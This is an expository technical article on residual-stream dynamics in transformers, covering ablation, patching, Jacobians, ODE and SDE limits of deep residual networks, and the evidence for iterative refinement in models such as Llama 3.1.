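# What the dynamics of residual networks imply for reading and steering transformer computation

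## Residual streams, layers and the tools used to study them

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine which token is likely to come next.

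The residual stream has the same width from the first layer to the last, so a researcher can compute next-token scores before the final layer. For example, when a 32-layer model is given the prompt "The capital of Italy is", "Paris" might score highest after 20 layers even though the model outputs "Rome", because the last 12 layers changed the scores.

On the iterative refinement account, the stream already held a rough estimate of the answer, and the later layers corrected it. On the path ensemble account, the output is a sum over many routes through the network that depend only weakly on one another, and that sum was incomplete after 20 layers. On the circuit account, a specific late component produced "Rome" from what specific earlier components had written, and would have failed without them. Which account is right affects whether the "Paris" reading meant anything, what happens to the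 answer if someone alters the stream at layer 20, and how anyone would notice that the answer had switched late.

### The block and the sum

Write h(l) for the residual stream entering layer l, counting from zero. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the standard layer as follows:

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

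h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

The attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions, but only earlier ones in these models. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Its input already includes the attention output of the same layer, so each layer consists of two successive steps. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) examines the open model Llama 3.1 8B in detail. This model has 32 layers, and therefore 64 steps, with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

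In the equations above, Norm rescales the copy of the stream that enters each sublayer and leaves the stream itself unchanged, a design called pre-norm. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises after each addition and so rescales everything accumulated up to that point. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two and found post-norm hard to train without a warm-up period of very small learning steps. A post-norm German-to-English translation model scored 8.45 on the BLEU quality measure without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models did comparably well with no warm-up. Modern language models predominantly use pre-norm, according to *DepthBench* (2026).

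With pre-norm, the layer equation unrolls into a plain sum:

h(L) = h(0) + [a(0) + m(0)] + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L−1) + m(L−1)]

Here h(0) is the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the input token, and L is the number of layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived this form for image classifiers in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*. They also tested a 110-layer network with 54 residual units in which they multiplied the shortcut by 0.5 at every unit, which shrinks the first unit's input by a factor of 2 to the power 54 by the end of the network. Training failed when they halved only the shortcut. When they halved the updates too, test error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the network with an unscaled shortcut.

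The sum can start at any layer. For the Italy prompt, h(32) equals h(20) plus the 24 update vectors from the next twelve layers (two per layer), so whatever changed "Paris" to "Rome" is in those vectors.

It is tempting to conclude from the sum that layers act independently. They don't, or at least the sum gives no reason to think so. Take two layers, with f standing for a layer's whole update:

h(2) = h(0) + f0(h(0)) + f1(h(0) + f0(h(0)))

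Deleting the first layer removes the term f0, but it also changes the value of f1 by changing its input. The additive form holds exactly on all three accounts, but they differ on how much f1 changes and in what way.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the vocabulary of components that "read from" and "write to" a shared stream, and most later work has kept it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes two newer designs that modify the stream. Attention Residuals replace the plain sum with a learned weighting over depth, and Hyper-Connections widen the single stream into several parallel ones. The equations in this section are for the ordinary single stream.

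### From the final vector to a word

The model normalises h(L) once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · Norm(h(L))

A token's logit, its raw score, is thus the dot product of its row with the normalised final vector. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The quantity to watch in the Italy example is the answer margin, the logit of "Rome" minus that of its strongest rival, "Paris":

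margin = (w(Rome) − w(Paris)) · Norm(h(L))

A margin of 2 makes "Rome" about 7.4 times as probable as "Paris", since e² is about 7.4. A margin of −2 does the reverse.

Each update contributes its own share of the margin, because the final vector is a sum and the dot product is linear. The embedding and the first 20 layers might contribute −3 and the last twelve layers +5, which leaves +2 and the answer "Rome". The only obstacle is normalisation, which isn't linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave it out of the equations in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reasoning that for a fixed input it is close to a linear map with a single rescaling factor and so only reweights the contributions. That is reasonable for dividing up the margin after a run, but less so for predicting the effect of changing an early update, because the change also alters the rescaling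 factor, which depends on the whole sum.

A lens maps an intermediate vector to vocabulary scores. The simplest lens applies W to that vector, here h(20) instead of h(32), which gives the "Paris" reading.

### Why length drops out and late updates count for less

Xiong and colleagues state layer normalisation for a vector v as

LayerNorm(v) = γ (v − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in v, and γ and β are learned. Multiply v by any positive number c. The mean becomes cμ, the standard deviation cσ, and c cancels. A stream ten times as long therefore yields the same normalised vector, apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. RMSNorm, the variant that most recent models use, skips the mean but has the same property. So every sublayer, and the unembedding at the end, responds to the direction of the residual stream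 and hardly at all to its length.

The stream's length still matters indirectly, because it determines how far an update of a given size can turn the stream. An update of length 5, at a right angle to the stream, turns a stream of length 10 by about 27 degrees but a stream of length 100 by less than 3 degrees.

And the stream does tend to lengthen. The squared length after an update u is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

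which is larger than before unless u points far enough against h. Updates at right angles to the stream lengthen it slowly, and updates along it lengthen it faster. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points to early training, when layer outputs lie in roughly the direction of the original embedding and the norm can grow almost linearly with the number of layers. In its comparisons, standard networks reached norms up to 120 times those of a design built to prevent the growth.

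The architecture allows larger late updates, which would compensate. But most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which Csordás and colleagues observe discourages such updates. They divided the length of each layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B by the length of the stream it joins, mostly using ten grade-school maths problems. The ratio stayed fairly high through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. *DepthBench* gives two names for the weakening of deep layers, the "Curse of Depth" and "Pre-LN dilution". *LayerRoPE* lists several remedies, including scaling down each block's normalised input by the square root of the block's depth.

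Late layers can still change an answer. A turn of 3 degrees is enough if the margin is small, or if the update lies along w(Rome) − w(Paris), the only direction that affects this choice. As the stream grows, reversing a large margin takes a larger update, but small margins can still be reversed up to the last layer.

### Removing, swapping and reading activations

Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what depends on it. If the margin for "Rome" falls from 2 to −1 when a researcher sets the MLP output of layer 24 to zero, the effect of that MLP is 3. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts is often a fairer test, since a zero vector may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Csordás and colleagues also ablate whole layers by setting h(s+1) equal to h(s), running the rest of the model as usual, and measuring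 how much each later layer's update changes. This directly addresses the question about f0 and f1. A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one because many behaviours have redundant pathways, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a component can contribute to the answer in the normal run and still make little difference when it is removed.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Take the prompts "The capital of France is", where the margin of "Rome" over "Paris" is −4, and "The capital of Italy is", where it is +4. A researcher copies the residual stream at one layer and position from the Italy run into the France run, lets the remaining layers compute, and finds a margin of +2. Barez and colleagues describe the usual score, the share of the difference between the runs that the patch recovers:

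recovery = (patched − France)/(Italy − France) = (2 − (−4))/(4 − (−4)) = 0.75

A value near 1 means the copied vector carries most of what separates the two prompts, given the rest of the France run. The score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the two original runs had similar margins.

A linear probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that a researcher trains on stored activations to predict some property, such as whether the country in the prompt is Italy. It involves no intervention on the model. If a probe on h(12) is right 95% of the time on new prompts, then h(12) contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Later layers may not use that information, however. A probe could detect "Italy" at layer 12 in a model that then answers "Paris". Barez and colleagues therefore count ordinary probing as correlational evidence.

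For comparing whole predictions, the standard measure is KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average, under a distribution P, of the logarithm of P over Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the final prediction P is 80% "Rome" and 20% "Paris", and the reading after layer 20, Q, is 30% "Rome" and 70% "Paris". With natural logarithms, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.53 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.58, so the order has to be stated. Csordás and colleagues use the measure to follow how intermediate readings approach the final prediction. However, it is a poor guide to which answer is most probable. If "Rome" goes from 49% to 51% and "Paris" has the rest, the favoured answer switches but the divergence is under 0.001.

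### The layer Jacobian

Ablation and patching make large changes. For small ones there is calculus. The layer Jacobian J(l) is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th number of h(l+1) changes with the j-th number of h(l). Since h(l+1) is h(l) plus an update,

J(l) = I + R(l)

where I is the identity matrix, which the skip connection contributes, and R(l) is the Jacobian of the update alone. For a stream of only two numbers, let R have rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0, −0.1). Then J has rows (1.1, 0.2) and (0, 0.9). Nudge the second number by 0.1, and the layer's output changes by 0.02 in the first number and 0.09 in the second. Most of the nudge went straight through on the skip connection.

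Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples and subtracted the identity to isolate R. The size of R relative to J fell from 0.963 to 0.518 over the depth of the model, so the identity is a minor part of the matrix in early layers, even though every factor contains it. Normalisation may account for some of the decline. Since Norm(ch) equals Norm(h), the derivative of Norm at ch is 1/c times its derivative at h. Doubling the stream's length therefore halves each sublayer's sensitivity to a change of a given size, other things equal.

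By the chain rule, the effect of a small early change δ on the final state is a product:

change in h(L) ≈ J(L−1) · … · J(l+1) · J(l) · δ

For two layers the product is

(I + R1)(I + R0) = I + R0 + R1 + R1R0

The first term, the identity, carries the nudge past both layers, R0 and R1 each carry it through one, and R1R0 carries it through both in turn. If R1R0 is negligible, the layers respond to the nudge separately to first order, but if it is large, the second layer's response depends on how the first layer changed it. He and colleagues stress that the identity term also gives the training signal a direct path from the output back to every layer, even when the weights in between are very small.

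Attention moves information between positions, so the same-position matrices in the product give only the effect at the position where the nudge began. Calculating the effect on later tokens also requires the cross-position derivatives, which Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyse in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the depth of transformers at between 6 and about 100 layers, which makes the product too short for the long-run growth rates of classical dynamics, so only finite-depth versions of those rates apply.

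A more serious limit is that a Jacobian is accurate only near the point where it was computed. Ostrow and colleagues add that an average of Jacobians over many prompts may not behave like any one of them. Replacing the Italy activation with the France one is a large change, so the Jacobian at the Italy prompt may predict its effect badly. A quick check is to halve the change and see whether the response also halves.

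## When a residual network behaves like a differential equation

The layer equation adds one update to the stream at each of L layers. Let s = l/L be the fraction of the depth already passed, and write each update as 1/L times a rate of change f:

h(s + 1/L) = h(s) + (1/L) · f(h(s), s)

Subtract h(s) from both sides and divide by 1/L. The left side is then the change in the stream per unit of depth, and if f settles down to a fixed function as L grows, it becomes a derivative:

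dh/ds = f(h, s), with s running from 0 to 1

This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE). A residual network is Euler's method applied to it. Euler's method is the simplest way to solve an ODE on a computer. It finds the rate of change at the current point, takes a short step along it, and repeats. For dh/ds = h starting from 1, the exact answer at s = 1 is e, about 2.718. Euler's method gives 2.677 with 32 steps and 2.697 with 64, so doubling the steps roughly halves the error.

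*A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (Weinan E, 2017) treats training as the control problem of choosing weights as a function of depth so that the flow carries each input somewhere useful. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2017) writes the step size into the residual update and uses the stability theory of ODEs to design new networks. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) replaces a stack of residual blocks with one function f and uses a numerical solver to determine where to evaluate it. On a standard handwritten-digit test, this model had an error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters.

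That model is an ODE by construction. Writing an ordinary network's update as 1/L times some function doesn't show that the network behaves like an ODE, because any update can be written that way. For example, a one-dimensional layer with update −2h sends 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, so the two paths cross, which solutions of a well-behaved one-dimensional ODE never do. The correspondence becomes useful if the gap between the network and an ODE shrinks as the network gets deeper, which is what smooth flow means here. Smooth flow would fit iterative refinement well, because neighbouring layers would then make similar small changes.

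### Small updates that vary slowly with depth

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bounded that gap for networks with an explicit factor of 1/L on each update:

gap ≤ (e^K − 1)/(2K) · C/L

K limits how sharply f varies with h, and C is the largest rate at which f changes along a path. The bound divides C by L, so it vanishes with depth only if C grows more slowly than L. If f differs by a fixed amount from each layer to the next, it changes by that amount within 1/L of depth, so C grows in proportion to L and the bound does not shrink.

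In one of their examples, the weight θ alternates between +1 and −1 from layer to layer, and each of the L layers adds θ²/L. Every layer therefore adds 1/L, for a total of 1. In an ODE whose weight moves continuously from +1 to −1 and back, the weight passes through zero, and the total is 1/3. The gap is 2/3 regardless of the number of layers.

Sander and colleagues proved that training preserves similarity between neighbouring layers when the residual blocks are linear. If neighbouring weights start within about 1/L of each other and the initial loss is small, gradient descent keeps them that close, and the network converges to an ODE at rate 1/L. Intuitively, this is because neighbouring layers receive nearly the same inputs and gradients. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) also proves that an ODE limit holds after training up to a given time.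 But Chizat points out in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) that rigorous results of this type had relied on initial weights tied across layers, unlike those used in practice.

The experiments of Sander and colleagues on image classifiers are mixed. Adding the 1/L factor to a 101-layer network left its accuracy at 95.5% on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and moved it from 77.8% to 77.9% on ImageNet. This shows that the factor does no harm, which is a long way from showing that the network follows an ODE. Running the layers backwards is a harder test. If steps are small, subtracting the update computed at the later state nearly recovers the earlier one:

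h(l) ≈ h(l+1) − (1/L) · f(h(l+1), l/L)

Training the 101-layer network on ImageNet failed when the states in a stage of 23 blocks were recovered this way. The recovery depends only on the updates and their sensitivity being bounded, not on neighbouring weights being similar, so the likely cause is step size. The same method worked on a network that started with identical weights within each stage and then grew to 100 blocks per stage, where fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%. A real network can therefore be put into this regime, but ordinary training at ordinary depth had not done so.

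In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) measured how the weights of trained networks change as the networks get deeper. Depending on details such as the smoothness of the activation function, they found either an ODE different from the usual one or a stochastic differential equation (SDE, an equation with a random-walk term), and sometimes neither. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) calls the SDE case a "diffusive regime" and argues that it is relevant to weights trained in practice.

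### Dividing by L or by the square root of L

The limit is an ODE or a random walk depending on how fast the updates shrink and how their directions are related. If 100 layers each produce an update of length 1 before scaling, the sum has length about 10, the square root of 100, when the directions are random and independent, and length 100 when they are all the same.

| Factor on each update | Total, random directions | Total, shared direction |
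|---|---|---|
| 1/L = 1/100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1/√L = 1/10 | 1 | 10 |

With the 1/L factor, the random part vanishes as layers are added and the shared part remains, which gives an ODE. With 1/√L, the random part remains. In *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022), independent weights with 1/√L lead to an SDE, and weights that vary smoothly with depth lead to an ODE under 1/L. For a general factor L^(−α), *MuCon* (2026) gives the accumulated variance of independent updates as L^(1−2α), which grows without bound as depth increases if α is below 1/2. *GQA-μP* (2026) notes that with α above 1, the residual branches vanish in the limit and the dynamics become trivial.

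A random-walk path has no derivative because its slope keeps growing as layers are added. In a network with L layers, a typical step has length about 1/√L and covers 1/L of the depth, so its slope is about √L. If the residual stream followed such a path, the direction of layer 20's update would do little to help predict the direction of layer 21's.

Chizat worked out the remaining combination, independent random weights with 1/L scaling, and found that it also leads to an ODE:

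dh/ds = average of φ(h, Z(s))

Here φ is the output of one unit, such as a neuron or an attention head, and Z(s) is a random draw from the distribution of weights at depth s. Each layer acts like a small sample from that distribution. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the error is at most of order

1/L + 1/√(LM)

where M is the number of units per layer. The 1/L is the usual error of Euler's method. The other term is a sampling error, like that of an opinion poll with LM respondents. This changes what "smooth" has to mean. In the bound of Sander and colleagues the weights themselves had to vary slowly from layer to layer, whereas here neighbouring layers can have quite different weights as long as their distributions vary slowly.

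The theorem gives less reassurance at the size of real models. For perceptron blocks, Chizat replaces the sampling term with √(D/(LM)), where D is the width of the stream. If M is about equal to D, this term is 1/√L, or 0.18 at 32 layers and 0.09 at 128. It is then multiplied by a constant that depends on how long training lasts. Chizat's experiments match the predicted rates closely, but they use ten training examples in ten dimensions and 100 gradient steps. The analysis also extends to a transformer, with a rate of change that is half attention and half MLP.

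Some practical evidence favours 1/L. *Don't be lazy* (2025), as described in *MuCon*, argues that a stable start to training isn't enough to determine the scaling, and makes the case for 1/L in transformers with a recipe called CompleteP. Under 1/√L, each block becomes linear in its own weights as depth grows, which Chizat calls the "lazy ODE" regime, and the CompleteP experiments suggested that this hurts performance. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) compared the two scalings in GPT-2-style transformers. As depth increased, the best learning rate stayed about the same with CompleteP-style scaling but shifted with 1/√L. However, these results concern how well models train, and the standard transformer layer has no depth factor, so any shrinkage has to come from the trained weights and the growth of the stream.

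Trained language models partly behave this way. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle through which each layer turns the stream in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. In the middle layers, the average angle fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's number of layers. The first and last layers turned the stream by close to 90 degrees however many layers the model had, so a small-step approximation does not apply to them. Updates from neighbouring layers were also only weakly correlated, which counts against a smooth path from layer to layer. This is less of a problem for Chizat's averaged equation, because random differences between layers can cancel in the sum.

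### Attractors need one rule and enough time

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which nearby paths converge. If an answer were an attractor, a small disturbance in the middle of the network would die away by itself. For an equation dh/ds = f(h), where the same rule f applies throughout, one looks for attractors at points where f is zero and nearby paths move inwards.

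A transformer applies a different rule at each layer, which makes it a non-autonomous system. Layer 11 will generally change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged, so there may be no state that every layer leaves unchanged. The layers can still bring different paths closer together, but any claim that they do must specify which layers.

The network also stops after a finite number of layers. If every layer shrinks the difference between two paths by 10%, about 3% of it remains after 32 layers, compared with 72% if every layer shrinks it by 1%. Both systems would converge if they ran forever, but only the first converges much within 32 layers. Attractors, like long-run growth rates, therefore need finite-depth versions, as Farid notes.

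Haber and Ruthotto illustrate three possible behaviours with ten identical layers and a step of 0.1. One weight matrix drives paths apart, another pulls them all to the origin and erases the differences between inputs, and a third rotates them while roughly preserving distances. A stable ODE doesn't guarantee a stable network. For example, a linear ODE that rotates a vector at one radian per unit of time never changes its length, but an Euler step of 0.1 lengthens the vector by 0.5%, and a step of 1 lengthens it by 41%. Haber and Ruthotto therefore require small steps as well as weights that change slowly with depth. To encourage slow change, they propose penalising differences between layers, which ordinary weight decay doesn't do.

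### Tokens as particles

The equations above describe one stream vector, but attention makes each token's update depend on other tokens. The full state is the set of vectors, one per token, which move through the layers together like interacting particles. Farid likens attention to a force field that attracts and repels them. Because normalisation discards a vector's length, theorists often model the particles as points on a sphere.

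A case with two tokens shows why they might cluster. Suppose the tokens are at an angle θ, and all of attention's weight matrices are the identity, so that each token moves towards an average of the two, weighted by similarity. The weight on the other token is

w = e^(cos θ) / (e + e^(cos θ))

and the pull along the sphere is w sin θ. Both tokens move, so

dθ/ds = −2w sin θ

At 60 degrees, w is about 0.38, and the angle shrinks at about 37 degrees per unit of depth. It keeps shrinking unless the tokens start exactly opposite each other.

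Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues proved that, in the simplest setting, almost every starting arrangement of tokens collapses to a single point as depth goes to infinity. In this setting, every layer has the same weights, the query, key and value matrices are the identity, every token attends to every other, and there is no MLP.

None of these assumptions holds in a trained language model, and some of them strongly affect the result. Reversing the sign of the value matrix in the two-token example makes the tokens repel each other. With causal attention, the first token attends only to itself, so later tokens can't move it. An MLP can separate vectors that attention has brought together. Complete collapse would also make a model useless for predicting text, because positions with the same final vector give the same prediction. Partial clustering might still occur within a few tens of layers,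 but this has to be measured in each model.

### Fitting dynamics to trained models

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before each of its 64 sublayers, at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The correlation of individual coordinates between successive sublayers was above 0.8 even in early layers, and it rose with depth. The stream also moved further per step in later layers, and this distance increased most steeply in the last third.

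The skip connection would produce much of this continuity whatever the layers computed. To look for more structure, the study plotted each coordinate against its rate of change over depth. The paths made an average of 10.7 full rotations, compared with about zero when the layers were in random order. This shows that layer order matters, but random ordering is a weak control. A path in such a plot must move right while its rate of change is positive and left while it is negative, so any coordinate that rises and falls will tend to circle in one direction. A random walk with the same step sizes would be a better comparison.

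They also report attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. They replaced the stream with points on a two-dimensional grid, using one standard prompt as the baseline, and tracked where it went. The grid's axes were the two main directions of variation in the recorded states, which have 4,096 dimensions. States that converge in that plane could still diverge in other dimensions.

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted an explicit rule. A Koopman operator describes a nonlinear system by its effect on functions of the state, an effect that is linear even when the system isn't. The operator is infinite-dimensional, so in practice one approximates it. Kayal and Dashti used dynamic mode decomposition, which here amounts to finding a single matrix A such that

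h(l+1) ≈ A · h(l)

for every layer and every prompt on a topic. They fitted a separate matrix, of rank 100, for each of the 57 subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU, using 100 prompts per subject. The seven models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

If one matrix really described all the layers, the objection about different rules at different layers would lose much of its force. On the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B the fit looks excellent in the interior and poor at the ends:

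| Step | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

The score of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds because Kayal and Dashti compute it as one minus the squared relative error. A prediction that is off by 10% of the stream's length therefore scores 0.99, and copying the previous state would score that well wherever a layer changes the stream by only 10%. When they tested copying on five subjects, its error averaged over depth was 24.5%, and the fitted matrix reduced this by about a fifth, to 19.0%. They give no layer-by-layer baseline that would show how much of this improvement comes from the interior.

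Kayal and Dashti's comparison with a nonlinear method is also poor evidence that the layers are linear, because that method predicted badly. Its best fit had an error of 64%, far worse than copying. All the errors are for a single step from the true state, and they could build up if the matrix had to run through 30 layers on its own predictions. Kayal and Dashti also report no test on held-out prompts.

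The matrices contain stable information about topics. When Kayal and Dashti split each topic's prompts in half and fitted the halves separately, the main directions from one half identified the right topic in the other 97% of the time, against a chance level of 2%. They acknowledge that simpler summaries, such as a topic's average hidden state, might work as well. If the best matrix depends on the topic, it describes how the model handles one kind of input rather than a general law for the whole stream.

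### When the skip connection is no longer the identity

E considered a more general layer, in which the skip path applies some map to the stream and another map acts after the addition:

h(l+1) = g(skip(h(l)) + F(h(l)))

A deep network stays stable only if the derivative of the skip map followed by g is close to the identity. The halved shortcut that He and colleagues tested breaks this condition at every layer. Post-norm breaks it in one direction because it removes changes in the length of the residual stream vector, though it can leave small changes perpendicular to that vector nearly intact.

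Hyper-Connections replace the identity with a learned matrix that mixes their parallel streams at each step. If the matrix stretches some combination of streams by 5% per step, 64 steps stretch it about 23-fold. DeepSeek's later variant, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, prevents this growth by requiring the matrix to have non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to one. With two streams and a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average of the streams passes through unchanged, so it still meets E's condition. The difference between them shrinks by 20% per step, and less than a thousandth of it remains after 32 steps. The full set of streams would approach an ODE only if the mixing weakened in proportion to 1/L as layers were added. The constraint doesn't ensure this, so it should be measured in trained models.

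Attention Residuals depart further from the assumptions because they weight earlier outputs, so a layer's input depends on those outputs as well as on the latest vector. The continuous version would be an equation with memory, and two runs with the same vector at one layer could have different vectors at the next. In a standard transformer, patching the stream at every position of one layer determines all later computation. To do the same with Hyper-Connections, a researcher has to copy all the parallel streams. With Attention Residuals, they have to copy all the earlier outputs that later layers can still use.

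## Iterative refinement of a prediction

Iterative refinement is the claim that each layer's update to the stream improves the prediction. An equation for how the stream changes with depth does not determine whether this is true. On this account, successive layers hold one estimate in roughly the same coordinates, so a direction that favours "Rome" after layer 15 still favours it after layer 20. Repeating or removing an update should therefore change the precision of the estimate more than its content.

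If each of ten layers removes 20% of the remaining error, 10.7% of the original error is left after the last layer. Removing one layer raises this to 13.4%, and running one layer twice lowers it to 8.6%.

Smooth flow and refinement don't imply each other. An ODE that moves the residual stream in a circle around the target is smooth but never brings the stream closer. Layers that each multiply the error by −0.5 halve its size at every step, but they overshoot the target each time (the error goes 1, −0.5, 0.25), which no smooth one-dimensional flow could do.

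But "better" can mean either closer to the network's final state or lower in loss, the penalty that training minimises. The two papers that gave the account its present form use different meanings.

### Origins in image classifiers

Removing a layer from a trained residual network often does little damage, which would be odd if every layer computed new features. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that the first block of each stage makes a rough estimate of each feature and the later blocks refine it. A stage is a group of blocks in an image classifier whose states have the same dimensions. In their account, only the projection between stages changes what the features represent.

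Let a(k) be a feature's value after block k and A the value it converges to. The formal condition is

average over inputs of [a(k) − A] = 0

Each block's estimate can be wrong for any one image, as long as the errors average to zero across images. Subtracting this condition for one block from the same condition for the next shows that the average update between them must be zero.

Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, which has only three blocks, the estimates were too low. But nobody can observe A directly, and if the stage's final output stands in for it, a random walk would pass the same test, because after k of n steps it differs from its endpoint by the sum of the remaining n − k steps, which averages zero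 and has a spread proportional to √(n − k).

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, avoided this problem by using the loss. For a block that adds F to the state h,

loss(h + F) ≈ loss(h) + F · g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small update lowers the loss if its dot product with g is negative. Expanding block by block gives the final loss as the loss at some early block plus the sum of all the later dot products. Training lowers the total, so it tends to make these products negative.

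The measured cosine between F and g was indeed negative in every block, and more so in late ones. In the last blocks of a 110-layer network it was around −0.1. Two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional state there typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so chance doesn't explain the alignment. Yet only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the first-order argument doesn't explain the other 99%.

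In two of the four architectures tested, early blocks behaved differently from later ones. The first few changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing the first one severely damaged performance, whereas removing most later blocks had little effect. The difference was much weaker in the two networks with projections between stages, which suggests that early blocks change the representation when no projection does.

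The late blocks mostly affected borderline images, which Jastrzębski and colleagues defined as those whose classification would flip with a change of less than 10% in probability. The next block often corrected these classifications. They also ran the last block 20 extra times, after scaling down its output to stop the state from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 of them on average, so the gain was about five images out of 10,000. The extra runs lowered training loss but raised test loss.

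If late blocks all refine the prediction in a similar way, they should also be able to share weights. Sharing them naively made the network overfit. With separate normalisation at each step, a 110-layer network with shared weights had a test error of 6.62%. Without sharing, a 38-layer network with about as many parameters had an error of 6.99%, and a 110-layer network with three times as many had an error of 6.13%.

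*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) reports that the residual stream in language models also follows a path of decreasing loss, and that its rate of settling reflects the model's uncertainty about the next token.

### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues give the fullest account of what successive layers do in large language models. In Llama 3.1 70B, their main subject, the mid-network drop in relative update size is sharpest for attention. To see what the updates do to the existing content, they measured

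cosine of (a(l) + m(l)) with h(l)

This measure is near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. It is mostly negative through the rest of the first half, then turns sharply positive around the middle, where the updates shrink. The paper interprets negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them. It also warns that a layer can write new features while erasing or strengthening old ones, and that this measure would miss the new ones.

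Strengthening features already in the stream affects the prediction only if some are strengthened proportionally more than others, because normalisation removes any change in length alone. For example, adding (1, 0) to a stream of (3, 1) raises the ratio between the two features from 3 to 4, even though the cosine between the update and the stream is 0.95.

In the layer-skipping tests, they scored each later layer by the relative change in its update,

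‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

where u is the normal update and u′ the update after the skip. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, in case some layers matter only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though it affected the output about as much. So the late layers matter for the prediction but depend only weakly on each other.

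A variant of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network then had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a position can influence later ones only through attention in the layers above, and deeper layers have fewer above them. But this doesn't explain a sharp drop at the middle, where half the layers remain. The late layers seem instead to adjust the current prediction without producing results that later tokens use. Predictions read from intermediate layers also start approaching the final prediction at about the same depth.

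The cosines, skipping results and update sizes all come from the same ten grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The same division appears in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the sample, but it could be specific to maths. It is also not universal, since in Qwen3-32B the early layers contribute less than the late ones and barely build on each other's results from previous tokens. Integration across tokens starts at around layer 40 in that model.

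Harder problems might need more successive steps and so push important work into later layers. To check, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e(l) on later tokens:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The experiment used 20 examples for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts, and 20 for each difficulty level of the MATH benchmark. The score did not rise with hops or difficulty. This is evidence against circuits that extend deeper for harder problems, but a circuit that always occupied the same layers would give the same result.

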